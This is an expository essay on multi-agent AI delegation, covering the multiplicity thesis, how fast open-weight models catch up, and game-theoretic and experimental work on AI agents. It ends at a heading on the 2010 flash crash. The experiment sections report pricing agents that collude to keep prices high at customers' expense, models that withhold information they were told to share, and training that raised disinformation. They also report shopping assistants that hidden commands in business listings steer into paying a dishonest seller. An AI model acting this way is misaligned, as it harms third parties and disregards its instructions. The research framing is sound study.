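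Later writing on extinction risk, especially by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and by Nick Bostrom, made the idea of a single superintelligence familiar, though Bostrom also wrote about futures with several competing powers. If the first system to pass some threshold gets so far ahead that nothing can compete with it, other AI systems hardly matter, and the outcome depends on whether that one system does what its makers want. Critch explains in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) that forecasters call this scenario unipolar and one with several AI-enabled superpowers multipolar.

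The evidence that this picture shaped the technical research is second-hand. Raemon, a commenter on Critch's 2020 essay, thought that the institute expected whoever first built artificial general intelligence to have an overwhelming advantage, and that it considered working with most existing institutions rather a waste of time. He warned that this was a rough guess at the institute's views.

In the interview, Critch described a plan of this type, in which someone would invent a superintelligent machine that answers questions, align it with themselves, and ask it how to organise society. He called the plan mathematically valid but did not expect it to happen, because political tensions would rise as powerful institutions got closer to having such a machine.

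If the unipolar forecast is right, it justifies studying one AI system but gives much less reason to study one human. A system that dominates the world affects everybody in it, so the forecast supports studying multi/single delegation unless the system's makers are the only people whose wishes matter.

Critch and Krueger avoided starting from superintelligence because they didn't want to assume that AI systems behave roughly like rational agents. Bostrom's argument that nobody could stop a superintelligence seems to them to rely on that assumption. They grant that superintelligence makes it simpler to argue that AI could in principle cause extinction.

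### Christiano's narrow definition

In 2018, Paul Christiano defined alignment as getting an AI system to try to do what its operator wants, and he gave his reasons for defining it that way. He treated working out which thing is right as a separate problem. The definition allows for only one operator, which could be an institution, and whoever applies it has to decide who that operator is. It therefore also leaves out the questions of whose wishes count and how to weigh them against each other.

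In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano referred to the operator as "you", but his example of a typical failure was a system that wants a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. Switching from "you" to "humanity" makes no difference in a case that extreme, because neither the operator nor the public wants a world of paperclips. It would make a difference if the operator wanted something that other people didn't.

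Christiano preferred the narrow definition of alignment partly because he thought many of the problems it left out were much less urgent and would probably need different techniques. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his work, objected that some of them were crucial, including how to help people understand their own values and how to protect those values from manipulation by other AI systems. Saying that such problems fall outside "alignment" suggests that they matter less. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle priorities, and regretted having put it that way, but he still wanted to be able to discuss and work on the narrow problem separately.

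That is a fair reason to give the problem its own name, but not to neglect what the name leaves out. The definition also can't explain how the focus began, because it dates from 2018 and four of the five agendas that Critch and Krueger compared are older. Critch traces the technical use of "alignment" to a 2002 conference paper by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter, which was already about one user and one agent.

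### What customers pay for

Companies want AI systems to obey customers because customers pay for them. In the interview, Critch said that single/single alignment would not be neglected, since most sales in the world economy are to individual people and companies. He counted the Netflix challenge, a competition to predict which films viewers would like, as an alignment problem. He said academics neglected alignment while AI made little money, and work on it grew rapidly once AI became very profitable for anyone who could get it to do what customers wanted.

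Commercial demand explains the growth of single/single research much better than it explains why that research came first. It fits the finding that human feedback was the largest category of safety research at three leading AI companies. But in 2014 Soares and Fallenstein were writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit with no product to sell.

The early work was easy to reuse, which probably helped. Critch said one could take a random page of Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, pretend it was about personal assistants or household robots, and find it still made sense. He meant this as praise, because it let the work fit in with the rest of AI research.

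Critch also thinks that in most legal systems, harm is easier to define and punish when one party is responsible. If so, a company faces more legal risk from its own system's mistakes than from harm its system causes jointly with a competitor's.

Companies may build one system for many people, as Critch's interviewer, Lucas Perry, pointed out. That doesn't look single/single, but a company can do well by treating each customer as a separate case, because each judges the product mainly by what it does for her.

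These reasons don't show that researchers concerned with human survival should focus on the single/single case. Critch counts the commercial demand for this work as a reason for safety researchers to work on something else.

### Two groups of researchers

The people who knew most about the mathematics of groups usually didn't work on extinction risk from AI. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch worried about the "near-disjointness" of two sets of researchers, those who think technically about extinction risk from AI and those who think technically about processes that run through whole groups. The second set was large and growing because multi-agent reinforcement learning had become popular. But the people who had connected such processes with extinction were mostly in the humanities and social sciences, and they were not working out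 how to build AI systems.

Critch named one important exception, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). Its lead author, Allan Dafoe, ran a centre for AI governance, and the others were DeepMind researchers with strong backgrounds in multi-agent learning. But Critch remarked that Joel Leibo, one of the most notable of them, was not on DeepMind's safety team.

Specialists in multi-agent learning had their own reasons to avoid the subject. Critch and Krueger point out that computer scientists had no tradition of writing about the harm their work might do, and that the association with science fiction put some academics off. Critch's very rough impression in 2020 was that a sizeable share of researchers at a big machine learning conference would ask how anyone could worry about extinction when robots couldn't yet fold laundry. He thought fewer than one in ten intended to do something about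 the risk.

Critch did not count how many people belonged to both sets, so the claim rests on his knowledge of the field. It is consistent with what Delaney and colleagues later found at Google DeepMind, where the team working on game theory did not call its work safety research. The single/single focus may also have contributed to the separation, because a group that defines its problem as one human and one system has little reason to hire specialists in bargaining or voting.

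A researcher's published models can also be narrower than his views. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on the human and the robot, told Critch that a technological society as a whole must solve the problem of learning human preferences.

### Which reasons still hold in 2026?

In 2026, AI models work in large teams and for many customers, but it is still hard to get one model to do reliably what one person wants. Progress on that problem would help every team that uses the model. Studying a single system with a single user remains a good way to isolate some failures, but it leaves out much more of how people use AI than it did in 2016.

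The stepping-stone argument was a reason to study single/single delegation first, when the other cases could wait. Multi/multi delegation is now happening, whether or not anyone considers the single/single problem solved, so the same argument now supports moving on to the next step.

Arrow's 1951 theorem still holds, and Liu and colleagues' result applies directly to the reward models that companies use in training. But some training methods can represent a majority cycle, so researchers have less mathematical justification for assuming one principal than they used to.

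One system might still come to dominate all the others. But even people who expect this now have to consider a period in which many capable systems operate side by side, and what happens then could affect who builds the dominant system and how carefully they build it. The two groups of researchers have also moved closer together, since research agendas and at least one funder now treat risks from several AI systems as part of safety.

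Commercial demand has become a stronger influence on research, and it now favours different work. A customer who rents a team of fifty agents wants them to share information and not undo each other's work, so companies have good reason to study single/multi delegation. She has much less reason to pay for research on how her agents affect people who are not customers, or how they interact with a competitor's agents.

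## Would delegation to a powerful AI system stay single/single?

Critch and Krueger doubted that delegation would stay single/single. Their multiplicity thesis says that soon after researchers find methods for one person or institution to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will probably be incentives for other parties to acquire and share control of that system, for its creators or other institutions to replicate its capabilities, or for both. Delegation would then involve more principals if control were shared, and more AI systems if the capabilities were replicated.

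Critch and Krueger describe four routes:

- **Outside claims.** Other parties want to own the system or share control of it because it could have such a large impact. This leads from single/single to multi/single delegation.
- **A split among the creators.** The creators disagree about how to use the system, perhaps because they never expected it to work and so never discussed the matter. People who had acted as one principal become several, which also leads to multi/single.
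- **Sale of copies.** The creators duplicate the system and sell the copies to outside buyers. This leads from single/single or multi/single to multi/multi.
- **Replication by rivals.** Other research groups see what the system can do and build their own, for profit or out of intellectual interest. This leads to multi/multi as well.

The thesis is only that certain incentives would probably exist. It could be true even if a government wanted control of a system and failed to get it, or a company turned down every buyer. That makes it easy to defend, but safety depends on whether people act on these incentives and succeed. Events since 2020 are some evidence about that, although they involve systems that people can still switch off. The thesis also includes no specific timeframe for "soon".

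### How quickly do rivals catch up?

Replication is the easiest route to measure because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The strongest models are usually closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's own service. The time an open-weight model takes to match an older closed one shows how long only closed models have a capability. This lag probably overstates how long the leading developer is the only one with that capability, since other companies with closed models may catch up earlier.

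Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, using an index that combines many capability tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag of open models |
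|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills of two leading open models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills of the leading open model | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

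The private benchmarks are probably the fairer test, because developers can't train models on questions they haven't seen. Results on these benchmarks suggest that some of the apparent catching up comes from training on public benchmark questions. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found the Chinese model GLM-5.2 significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models. But every lag in the table is shorter than a year.

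The followers also need less money to run what they have copied. AISI built a simulated corporate network and tested models on a 32-step attack that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a closed Anthropic model less than seven months older. Each run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5.

Withholding a model may not be enough for a developer to keep a capability to itself. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The comparison covers only one capability, and Zhipu's model may have been much weaker in others.

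Selling access also makes replication easier. A rival can ask a model questions, collect the answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. The House committee cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had done this to American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. If so, the lag is short partly because the leader sells access. A laboratory that kept its best system private would deny rivals this shortcut, but they would still know that such a system can be built.

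Distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* makes the same accusation, but acknowledges that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, most American companies had not yet publicly replicated OpenAI's breakthrough in reasoning models.

Rivals are less certain to catch up in time with a system close to prepotent. In 2026 a four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If frontier progress became three times as fast and rivals stayed four months behind, the gap would be about 24 points. A leader might use that advantage to do something irreversible before anyone matched it. The measured lags support the multiplicity thesis as long as nothing decisive happens within a few months.

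### Selling copies and giving them away

Critch and Krueger expected creators to sell copies of a powerful system. Many Chinese developers have gone further and published the weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reported that by March 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 100,000 derivatives (modified versions) of Alibaba's Qwen models. Some derivatives may have no users, so the figure is better evidence of how easily copies multiply than of how many are in use.

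Two committees of the US House of Representatives spent seven months investigating where such models are used. Their chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released the findings on 20 November 2026 (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). The investigation focused on the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

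These examples don't show how much of the companies' work the models do. Anysphere built Composer 2 on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But Airbnb said its AI ran overwhelmingly on American models and it used a few Chinese ones through approved American providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. The chairs concede that much of the use is hard to track, since anyone can download, adapt and rename a model, then build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

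The motive for this copying is only partly the one Critch and Krueger had in mind. The chairs argue that the Chinese state is backing cheap models to make other countries dependent on them, and that leading developers are accepting heavy losses with the state's support. The chairs want to restrict Chinese models, so they have a reason to emphasise strategy over ordinary competition for customers. But they also point to signs that developers now want to be paid, such as new licences that require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

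Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. That could slow the spread of the next generation, but it wouldn't bring back the models people have already downloaded. AISI points out that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can never again withdraw the model or control who uses it. One company's decision to release weights can therefore make delegation multi/multi irreversibly.

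### Disputes over control

Outsiders' claims on a system are harder to count than downloads. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic comes closest to the route Critch and Krueger described. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the government designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

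The courts have disagreed. A federal judge in California ruled in August that the Pentagon had acted illegally. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national-security work that the Pentagon considered authorised.

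If the two sides had agreed on the outer limits on use, this would have remained a single/single case. They were fighting over who sets those limits, which made the dispute multi/single. But the Pentagon didn't end up sharing control of Claude. It kept the right to remove Claude from its systems, and it could use a rival's model instead. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) notes that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. An outsider who can buy from a rival has less need to demand control over one company's system. If Claude had been the only model good enough for the work, the government would have had much more reason to demand that control.

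Critch and Krueger hope that if different groups can share the oversight of a system, research teams may have less incentive to race each other to build competing ones.

The US government has also shown interest in part-ownership. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A month later Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, described a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for leading AI companies to give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. A 5% holding would give the public some of the profits but little say in what the systems do.

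The White House asked for less still in the accord that six companies signed in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Outsiders clearly have an incentive to seek control, but up to late 2026 the American government had acted on it only in some areas.

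Disputes among creators have not turned out as Critch and Krueger predicted. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, later sued it. One issue, according to Fortune (2026), was whether its leaders had violated a charitable trust by restructuring the company so that the nonprofit board no longer had sole control over the for-profit arm. OpenAI replied that Musk had sued because he couldn't have unilateral control. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026 because he had filed too late, so the ruling did not settle what the founders had agreed.

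They were arguing about control of a company, and only indirectly about how to use a particular AI system. The quarrel did not lead to shared control either. Musk founded a competing developer, xAI, in 2023 (The Next Web, *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*). Critch and Krueger expected a split among creators to add principals to one system, but this split also added another developer with its own systems, which moved delegation towards multi/multi.

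### One leader, one project or a few suppliers

These incentives might not lead to multiplicity if one developer gained such a lead that nobody could catch up, especially if its AI sped up its own research. The developer could then refuse to sell copies, and replication would fail. The other two routes, which both lead to multi/single delegation, would remain open, because outsiders would most want to influence a system that nobody else can match, and its owners would have the most to quarrel about.

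Even if the leader's staff stayed united and kept everyone else out, they would probably run more than one copy of the system, because many copies working in parallel get more done. Under operational separation, these copies would count as many systems, so the delegation would be single/multi. Delegation could stay single/single, but a decisive lead would not be enough to ensure it. The leader would also need a united leadership, no outside party with any real influence, and a single tightly integrated system.

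A state could instead take control of development. Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that a technology this dangerous can't be left to oligarchs. Adam Thierer disagrees in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), and observes that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for central control.

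Nationalisation would reduce the number of developers in one country, but it would also bring the country's political disagreements into the project. A defence ministry might want the system to design weapons, a health ministry might want it to look for drugs, and the legislature that funds both might have different priorities. Unless the state settled such conflicts before they reached the system, it would not be a single principal. The member states of an international project would be separate principals from the start, and they would need rules for deciding what to ask of the shared system.

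Centralisation would also have to overcome how far AI has already spread. An American state project wouldn't stop Chinese laboratories, and no project could recall downloaded weights. But open models are still months behind the frontier, so governments that agreed to centralise only the most powerful future systems could leave the old ones in circulation, provided they stopped anyone else from catching up for as long as the arrangement lasted.

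The third possibility, a few dominant suppliers, is closer to the present situation. Suppose three companies supplied the AI for every business in the world. All those businesses would depend on a few different models, but each would run its own copy, so this would be multi/multi delegation. But each supplier would decide how all its copies behave, and customers with conflicting wishes would press it to change the same underlying model. In that respect, they would be in a multi/single dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic.

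Critch and Krueger don't treat a world of many systems as inevitable or as a goal. They consider the possibility that researchers will find the relationships between nearly prepotent systems too complex to arrange in a clearly safe way. Researchers could then argue that humanity should build no more than one very powerful system, or none if serving many people with one system also proved too difficult. If the relationships turned out to be manageable, the systems might help keep one another in check. Either way, researchers would have to study how several systems interact before they could tell whether allowing only one was safer.

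## Can AI systems that each serve their own user do harm together?

Two AI systems can each do exactly what their own users want and still leave both users worse off. Suppose the boards of two rival companies each put an AI manager in charge of releasing new products. Each manager can keep or drop human review, in which an employee checks every release. Review takes time, so if only one company drops it, that company wins customers from its rival. If both drop it, neither wins customers, and both release products with mistakes that a reviewer would have caught.

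| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A drops review | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps review, A's board gets 3 points if its manager keeps review and 4 if its manager drops it. If B drops review, A's board gets 1 point if its manager keeps review and 2 if its manager drops it. Dropping review is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Two perfectly aligned managers therefore both drop it, and the boards get 4 points in total instead of 6. This is a social dilemma, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would.

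The boards would face the same temptation if they made the decision themselves, so the example shows only that aligning each system with its user doesn't remove social dilemmas, not that AI makes them worse. Repeating the choice might remove the dilemma. If the companies choose every month, a manager that drops review gains 1 point at once but loses 1 point in every later month if its rival responds by dropping review for good. Two patient managers might keep review for that reason alone.

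Cooperation between the managers isn't enough either. Suppose both managers pursue more computing power for its own sake. They agree to drop review and spend the savings on computers that neither company needs. Both keep the agreement and get the computers, but each board is left with 1 point, so the boards' total falls to 2. The boards would have done better with loyal managers that failed to cooperate.

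### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) develops a general model of such cases. In a delegation game, each principal has their own AI agent, and only the agents choose actions. Each principal and each agent has a score for every combination of actions, which represents how much they like the result. A loyal manager has the same scores as its principal, while a manager that wants computers has different ones.

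Sourbut and colleagues distinguish problems of control, where an agent fails its own principal, from problems of cooperation, where the agents fail to work well together. Either kind can come from the agents' goals or their capabilities. This gives four measures, each from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Meaning | Boards' game with loyal managers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | 1 |
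| Individual capability | How close an agent comes to its best available result, given what the others do | 1 |
| Collective alignment | How closely the agents' preferences match those of the group as a whole | About 0.05 |
| Collective capability | How much the agents gain by cooperating, as a share of what they could gain | 0 |

One can't compare raw scores directly, because multiplying someone's scores by ten or adding five to each leaves her preferences unchanged. Sourbut and colleagues therefore shift and rescale every set of scores to a standard form. If û stands for a principal's standardised scores and u for her agent's, then

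individual alignment = 1 − ½ × (distance between û and u).

Identical preferences give 1 and exactly opposite preferences give 0. When B keeps review, A's manager can get either 3 or 4 points, so a manager that tossed a coin would average 3.5 and have an individual capability of 0.5.

Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the total. The figure of 0.05 follows from the settings in Sourbut and colleagues' experiments. It is low because most changes that help one board hurt the other. Collective capability is 0 because the managers average 2 points, the same as if they had not cooperated. It would be 1 if they found a way to keep review and averaged 3 points.

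### What the model proves

Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly loyal and rational agents can lose almost everything at stake, even when there are only two agents with two actions each. The amount at stake is the difference between the principals' average score if each got her best result and their average score if each got her worst. In the boards' game these averages are 4 and 1, so 3 points are at stake, and the managers lose 1 of them. Now suppose that each board gets 100 if both companies keep review and 1 if both drop it. If only one company drops it, that company gets 101 and the other gets 0. Dropping review is still better for each company whatever the other does, but the managers now lose 99 of the 101 points at stake.

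Sourbut and colleagues also prove that the loss can be almost total even when the agents want nearly the same thing. One example is a version of the traveller's dilemma from economics. Suppose each manager chooses how long to test a product, from 2 to 100 hours. Customers trust this type of product only as much as its least-tested version, so both boards get one point for each hour of the shorter test. If one company tests for less time, it also takes 2 points from the other.

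If both managers test for 100 hours, each board gets 100 points. A manager that stops after 99 hours gets its board 101, so its rival does better to stop after 98, and so on down to 2 hours and 2 points each. The boards agree that long tests are much better than short ones, and their collective alignment is above 0.9, but their loyal managers still lose 98 of the 101 points at stake. People who play the traveller's dilemma often choose high numbers when the bonus for undercutting is small, but the theorem is about agents that follow their principals' separate interests through every step of the undercutting.

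Even perfect alignment and perfect cooperation together don't guarantee the highest total for the principals. Suppose the managers must choose between a joint project worth 3 points to board A and nothing to board B, and another worth nothing to A and 5 points to B. Each manager prefers the same project as its board, but A's manager counts each point as ten. The managers add up their own scores and choose the first project, 30 to 5, although the second is worth more to the boards in total. The choice is efficient, because switching projects would help B only by hurting A, but it gives A's interests too much weight.

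The main theorem combines these problems into an upper limit on how far the principals' average score can fall short of the best possible:

loss ≤ A + r × (M + F) + C.

A is the contribution from agents wanting something different from their principals, M from agents' individual mistakes, F from failed cooperation, and C from unequal weighting. The factor r converts agents' scores into principals' scores. F equals (1 − collective capability) times the gap between the best average and the worst average that the agents could settle on if each did the best it could for itself. In the boards' game, A, M and C are all 0 and r is 1, so the limit is (1 − 0) × (3 − 2) = 1, which is exactly what each board loses.

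This is only an upper limit, so a large term removes the guarantee but doesn't make a bad result certain. Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten possible results each and changed one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9. The principals did better as any of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, and they attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. Nobody knows how closely random games resemble real markets, so these simulations don't show which problem researchers should work on first.

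The model makes several simplifying assumptions. Each principal has exactly one agent and delegates to it completely, so a board can't notice the trouble and bring the reviewers back. Averaging the principals' scores also assumes that one person's points are comparable with another's. Most importantly, the model doesn't count the welfare of anyone who isn't a principal. If A's and B's managers fixed prices and made both boards rich, their collective capability would still be excellent under the model, despite their customers' losses.

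### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Lewis Hammond, who co-wrote the paper on delegation games, also led a large survey of the field for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide group failures into three kinds:

- Miscoordination is a failure to work together by agents that have the same goal.
- Conflict happens when agents with different goals miss a result that would be better for some of them and worse for none. The boards' game is an example.
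- Collusion is cooperation between agents that ought to be competing, such as sellers in a market.

To study miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars move right to let an ambulance pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each trained copy was following the rule it had learned. The researchers chose rules that clash, so the high failure rate is weak evidence of how often such clashes would occur on real roads.

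Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which more capable agents could make worse by pursuing their principals' separate interests more effectively. Experiments on these problems are most informative when they show whether the agents were doing what their principals had asked. If they weren't, better single/single alignment might be enough to fix the problem.

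### Pricing agents that keep prices high

The clearest case of obedient agents doing harm comes from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), in which two language-model agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, an agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. It could leave notes for itself but could not message the other agent, and nobody told it that its rival was an AI system. Its main instruction was to maximise its user's long-run profit, and nothing in the instructions suggested colluding.

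The first experiments used GPT-4, and in February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated one of them with GPT-5.2. Each item cost the firm 1 to make, in standardised units. The competitive price, at which each firm is setting its best price for a single round given the other's price, was 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. Over the last 50 rounds, the GPT-5.2 agents charged an average of 1.79, about 22% above the competitive price. Each firm's profit averaged 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly.

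Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect on prices in the GPT-4 experiments. In one version, agents were instructed not to take actions that undermine profitability. The other version included the statement that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, and the firms' combined profits were close to those of a monopolist. In another test, instructing agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones hardly changed the prices.

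The GPT-4 agents behaved much as the two patient managers would if they kept human review for fear of retaliation. When one agent cut its price, the other tended to charge less over the next several rounds, and when one raised its price, the other tended to follow. The agents sometimes wrote about avoiding a price war in their notes, but only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned price wars, so the notes alone are weak evidence of a motive. Fish and colleagues therefore rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and resumed it. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

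These agents did their jobs, and both firms earned more than they would have under competition, at the expense of customers, who were not principals. No merchant has to intend this result. Fish and colleagues point out that a cautious merchant could ask the model beforehand whether it would collude. When they asked ChatGPT, it replied that it would not.

The simulated market had only two sellers, and no new firm could enter with lower prices. There was still some competitive pressure, because when GPT-4 agents with different instructions faced each other, the one whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more. A firm that noticed this might rewrite its agent's instructions, although both agents still charged more than the competitive price.

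There is similar evidence from real markets. Many German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing programs in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research which found that adopting these programs raised margins by 28% where two stations competed. The programs were not language models, so the problem isn't limited to that type of AI.

### Agents that share a resource

Shared resources are a harder test of whether agents can avoid conflict, because agents must take less now to cooperate. In GovSim, a set of simulations from 2024, groups of language-model agents fish in a lake, graze animals on a common pasture or manage pollution. If they take or pollute too much, the resource collapses. Hammond and colleagues report that the best of the 15 models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

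GovSim is difficult to interpret because a collapse hurts everyone who depends on the resource. The agents may have faced a real dilemma, where each did best by taking more before the others did, or they may have planned ahead poorly and so failed their own principals too. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) partly addresses this difficulty by comparing what agents do in a simulation of shared energy with what a planner in charge of the whole group could achieve. This separates a resource that nobody could have saved from one that the group could have saved but didn't. The paper also reviews earlier experiments and concludes that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation.

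Cooperating isn't always what the user wants, either. In a game from *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), six agents start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool is below 120 at the end, a catastrophe may destroy all their savings. In one version, the chance of catastrophe is zero, so any payment wastes the user's money. Payments are also wasted once the outcome is settled, for example because the pool has already reached 120. An agent that keeps paying in these situations is cooperative, but it isn't serving a user who only wants to keep her savings. Varying the risk therefore helps distinguish agents that respond to incentives from agents that cooperate regardless.

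Agents can also fail to cooperate when they share a goal. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that required information held by other agents. Every agent was instructed to maximise the group's success, and they lost nothing by sharing information. Some of the eight models still withheld information that others needed. These models failed to follow their instructions, even though they had no private reason to ignore them.

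Delegating decisions to machines can also help people cooperate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which cooperation increased when people chose autonomous agents to make their moves in group games, including games about a shared risk. The review suggests that choosing an agent works as a commitment, since people can no longer change course mid-game out of annoyance at somebody else's move. The agents had limited freedom, so the benefit might disappear with agents that constantly look for a better deal.

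Whether AI agents cooperated in these experiments depended on the model, the instructions and the game. The results don't support a general rule that AI agents are selfish or cooperative, and a user has little reason to expect an agent that cooperates in one setting to do so in another.

### Competing for an audience

Competition can also change what an AI system learns during training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote competing messages about the same subject, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini said which they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

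GPT-4o checked new messages for harmful content before and after training. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem for the version that used the comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist election messages | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Election disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
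| Social media posts encouraging harm | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Social media disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Across both training methods, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell. El and Zou emphasise that disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, but the absolute increase was small, from fewer than 2 posts in a hundred to fewer than 5. That could still mean a lot of false posts if a company published millions of them.

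The training made the messages more persuasive, which would satisfy a company that cares only about sales. El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before the training and one after, and people chose the later version in 520 of 925 cases.

But the models were also told to stay truthful, and training them for popularity made them follow that instruction less. A company that wanted its model to be both popular and truthful would therefore have an alignment problem with its own model. The competing messages also came from the same model, so the experiment is better evidence about the effects of training for persuasion than about how separate systems interact. It is still relevant to the boards' game, because a company that trains its model this way puts pressure on its rivals to do the same.

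### Agents that take the first offer

A more realistic market can fail for a simpler reason. *Magentic Marketplace*, by Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), simulated a market in which AI assistants bought meals or building services for customers from AI agents acting for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers told each assistant to find a business that met all its customer's requirements at the lowest price. They tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

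When the market showed assistants the three most suitable businesses, the best models came close to the ideal result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when searches returned more results. In one market, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

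The assistants rarely compared offers, which was part of the problem. In a test of how the order of offers affected their choices, they accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Businesses in such a market would gain more by replying faster than by cutting prices or cooking better food.

Some assistants were also easy to manipulate. Bansal and colleagues added false awards, invented reviews and hidden commands to some businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the dishonest business when its description contained hidden commands.

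Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to the assistants' mistakes. The assistants had the right goal but pursued it badly, so in the terms of delegation games this was mainly a failure of individual capability. These models date from 2025, and better ones may learn to wait for a second offer. If that removed the problem, it would be a success for single/single research, even though the harm occurred in a market with hundreds of participants. A seller's agent that lies to somebody else's assistant is a different problem, because it may be doing exactly what its own principal wants.

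### The flash crash of 2010

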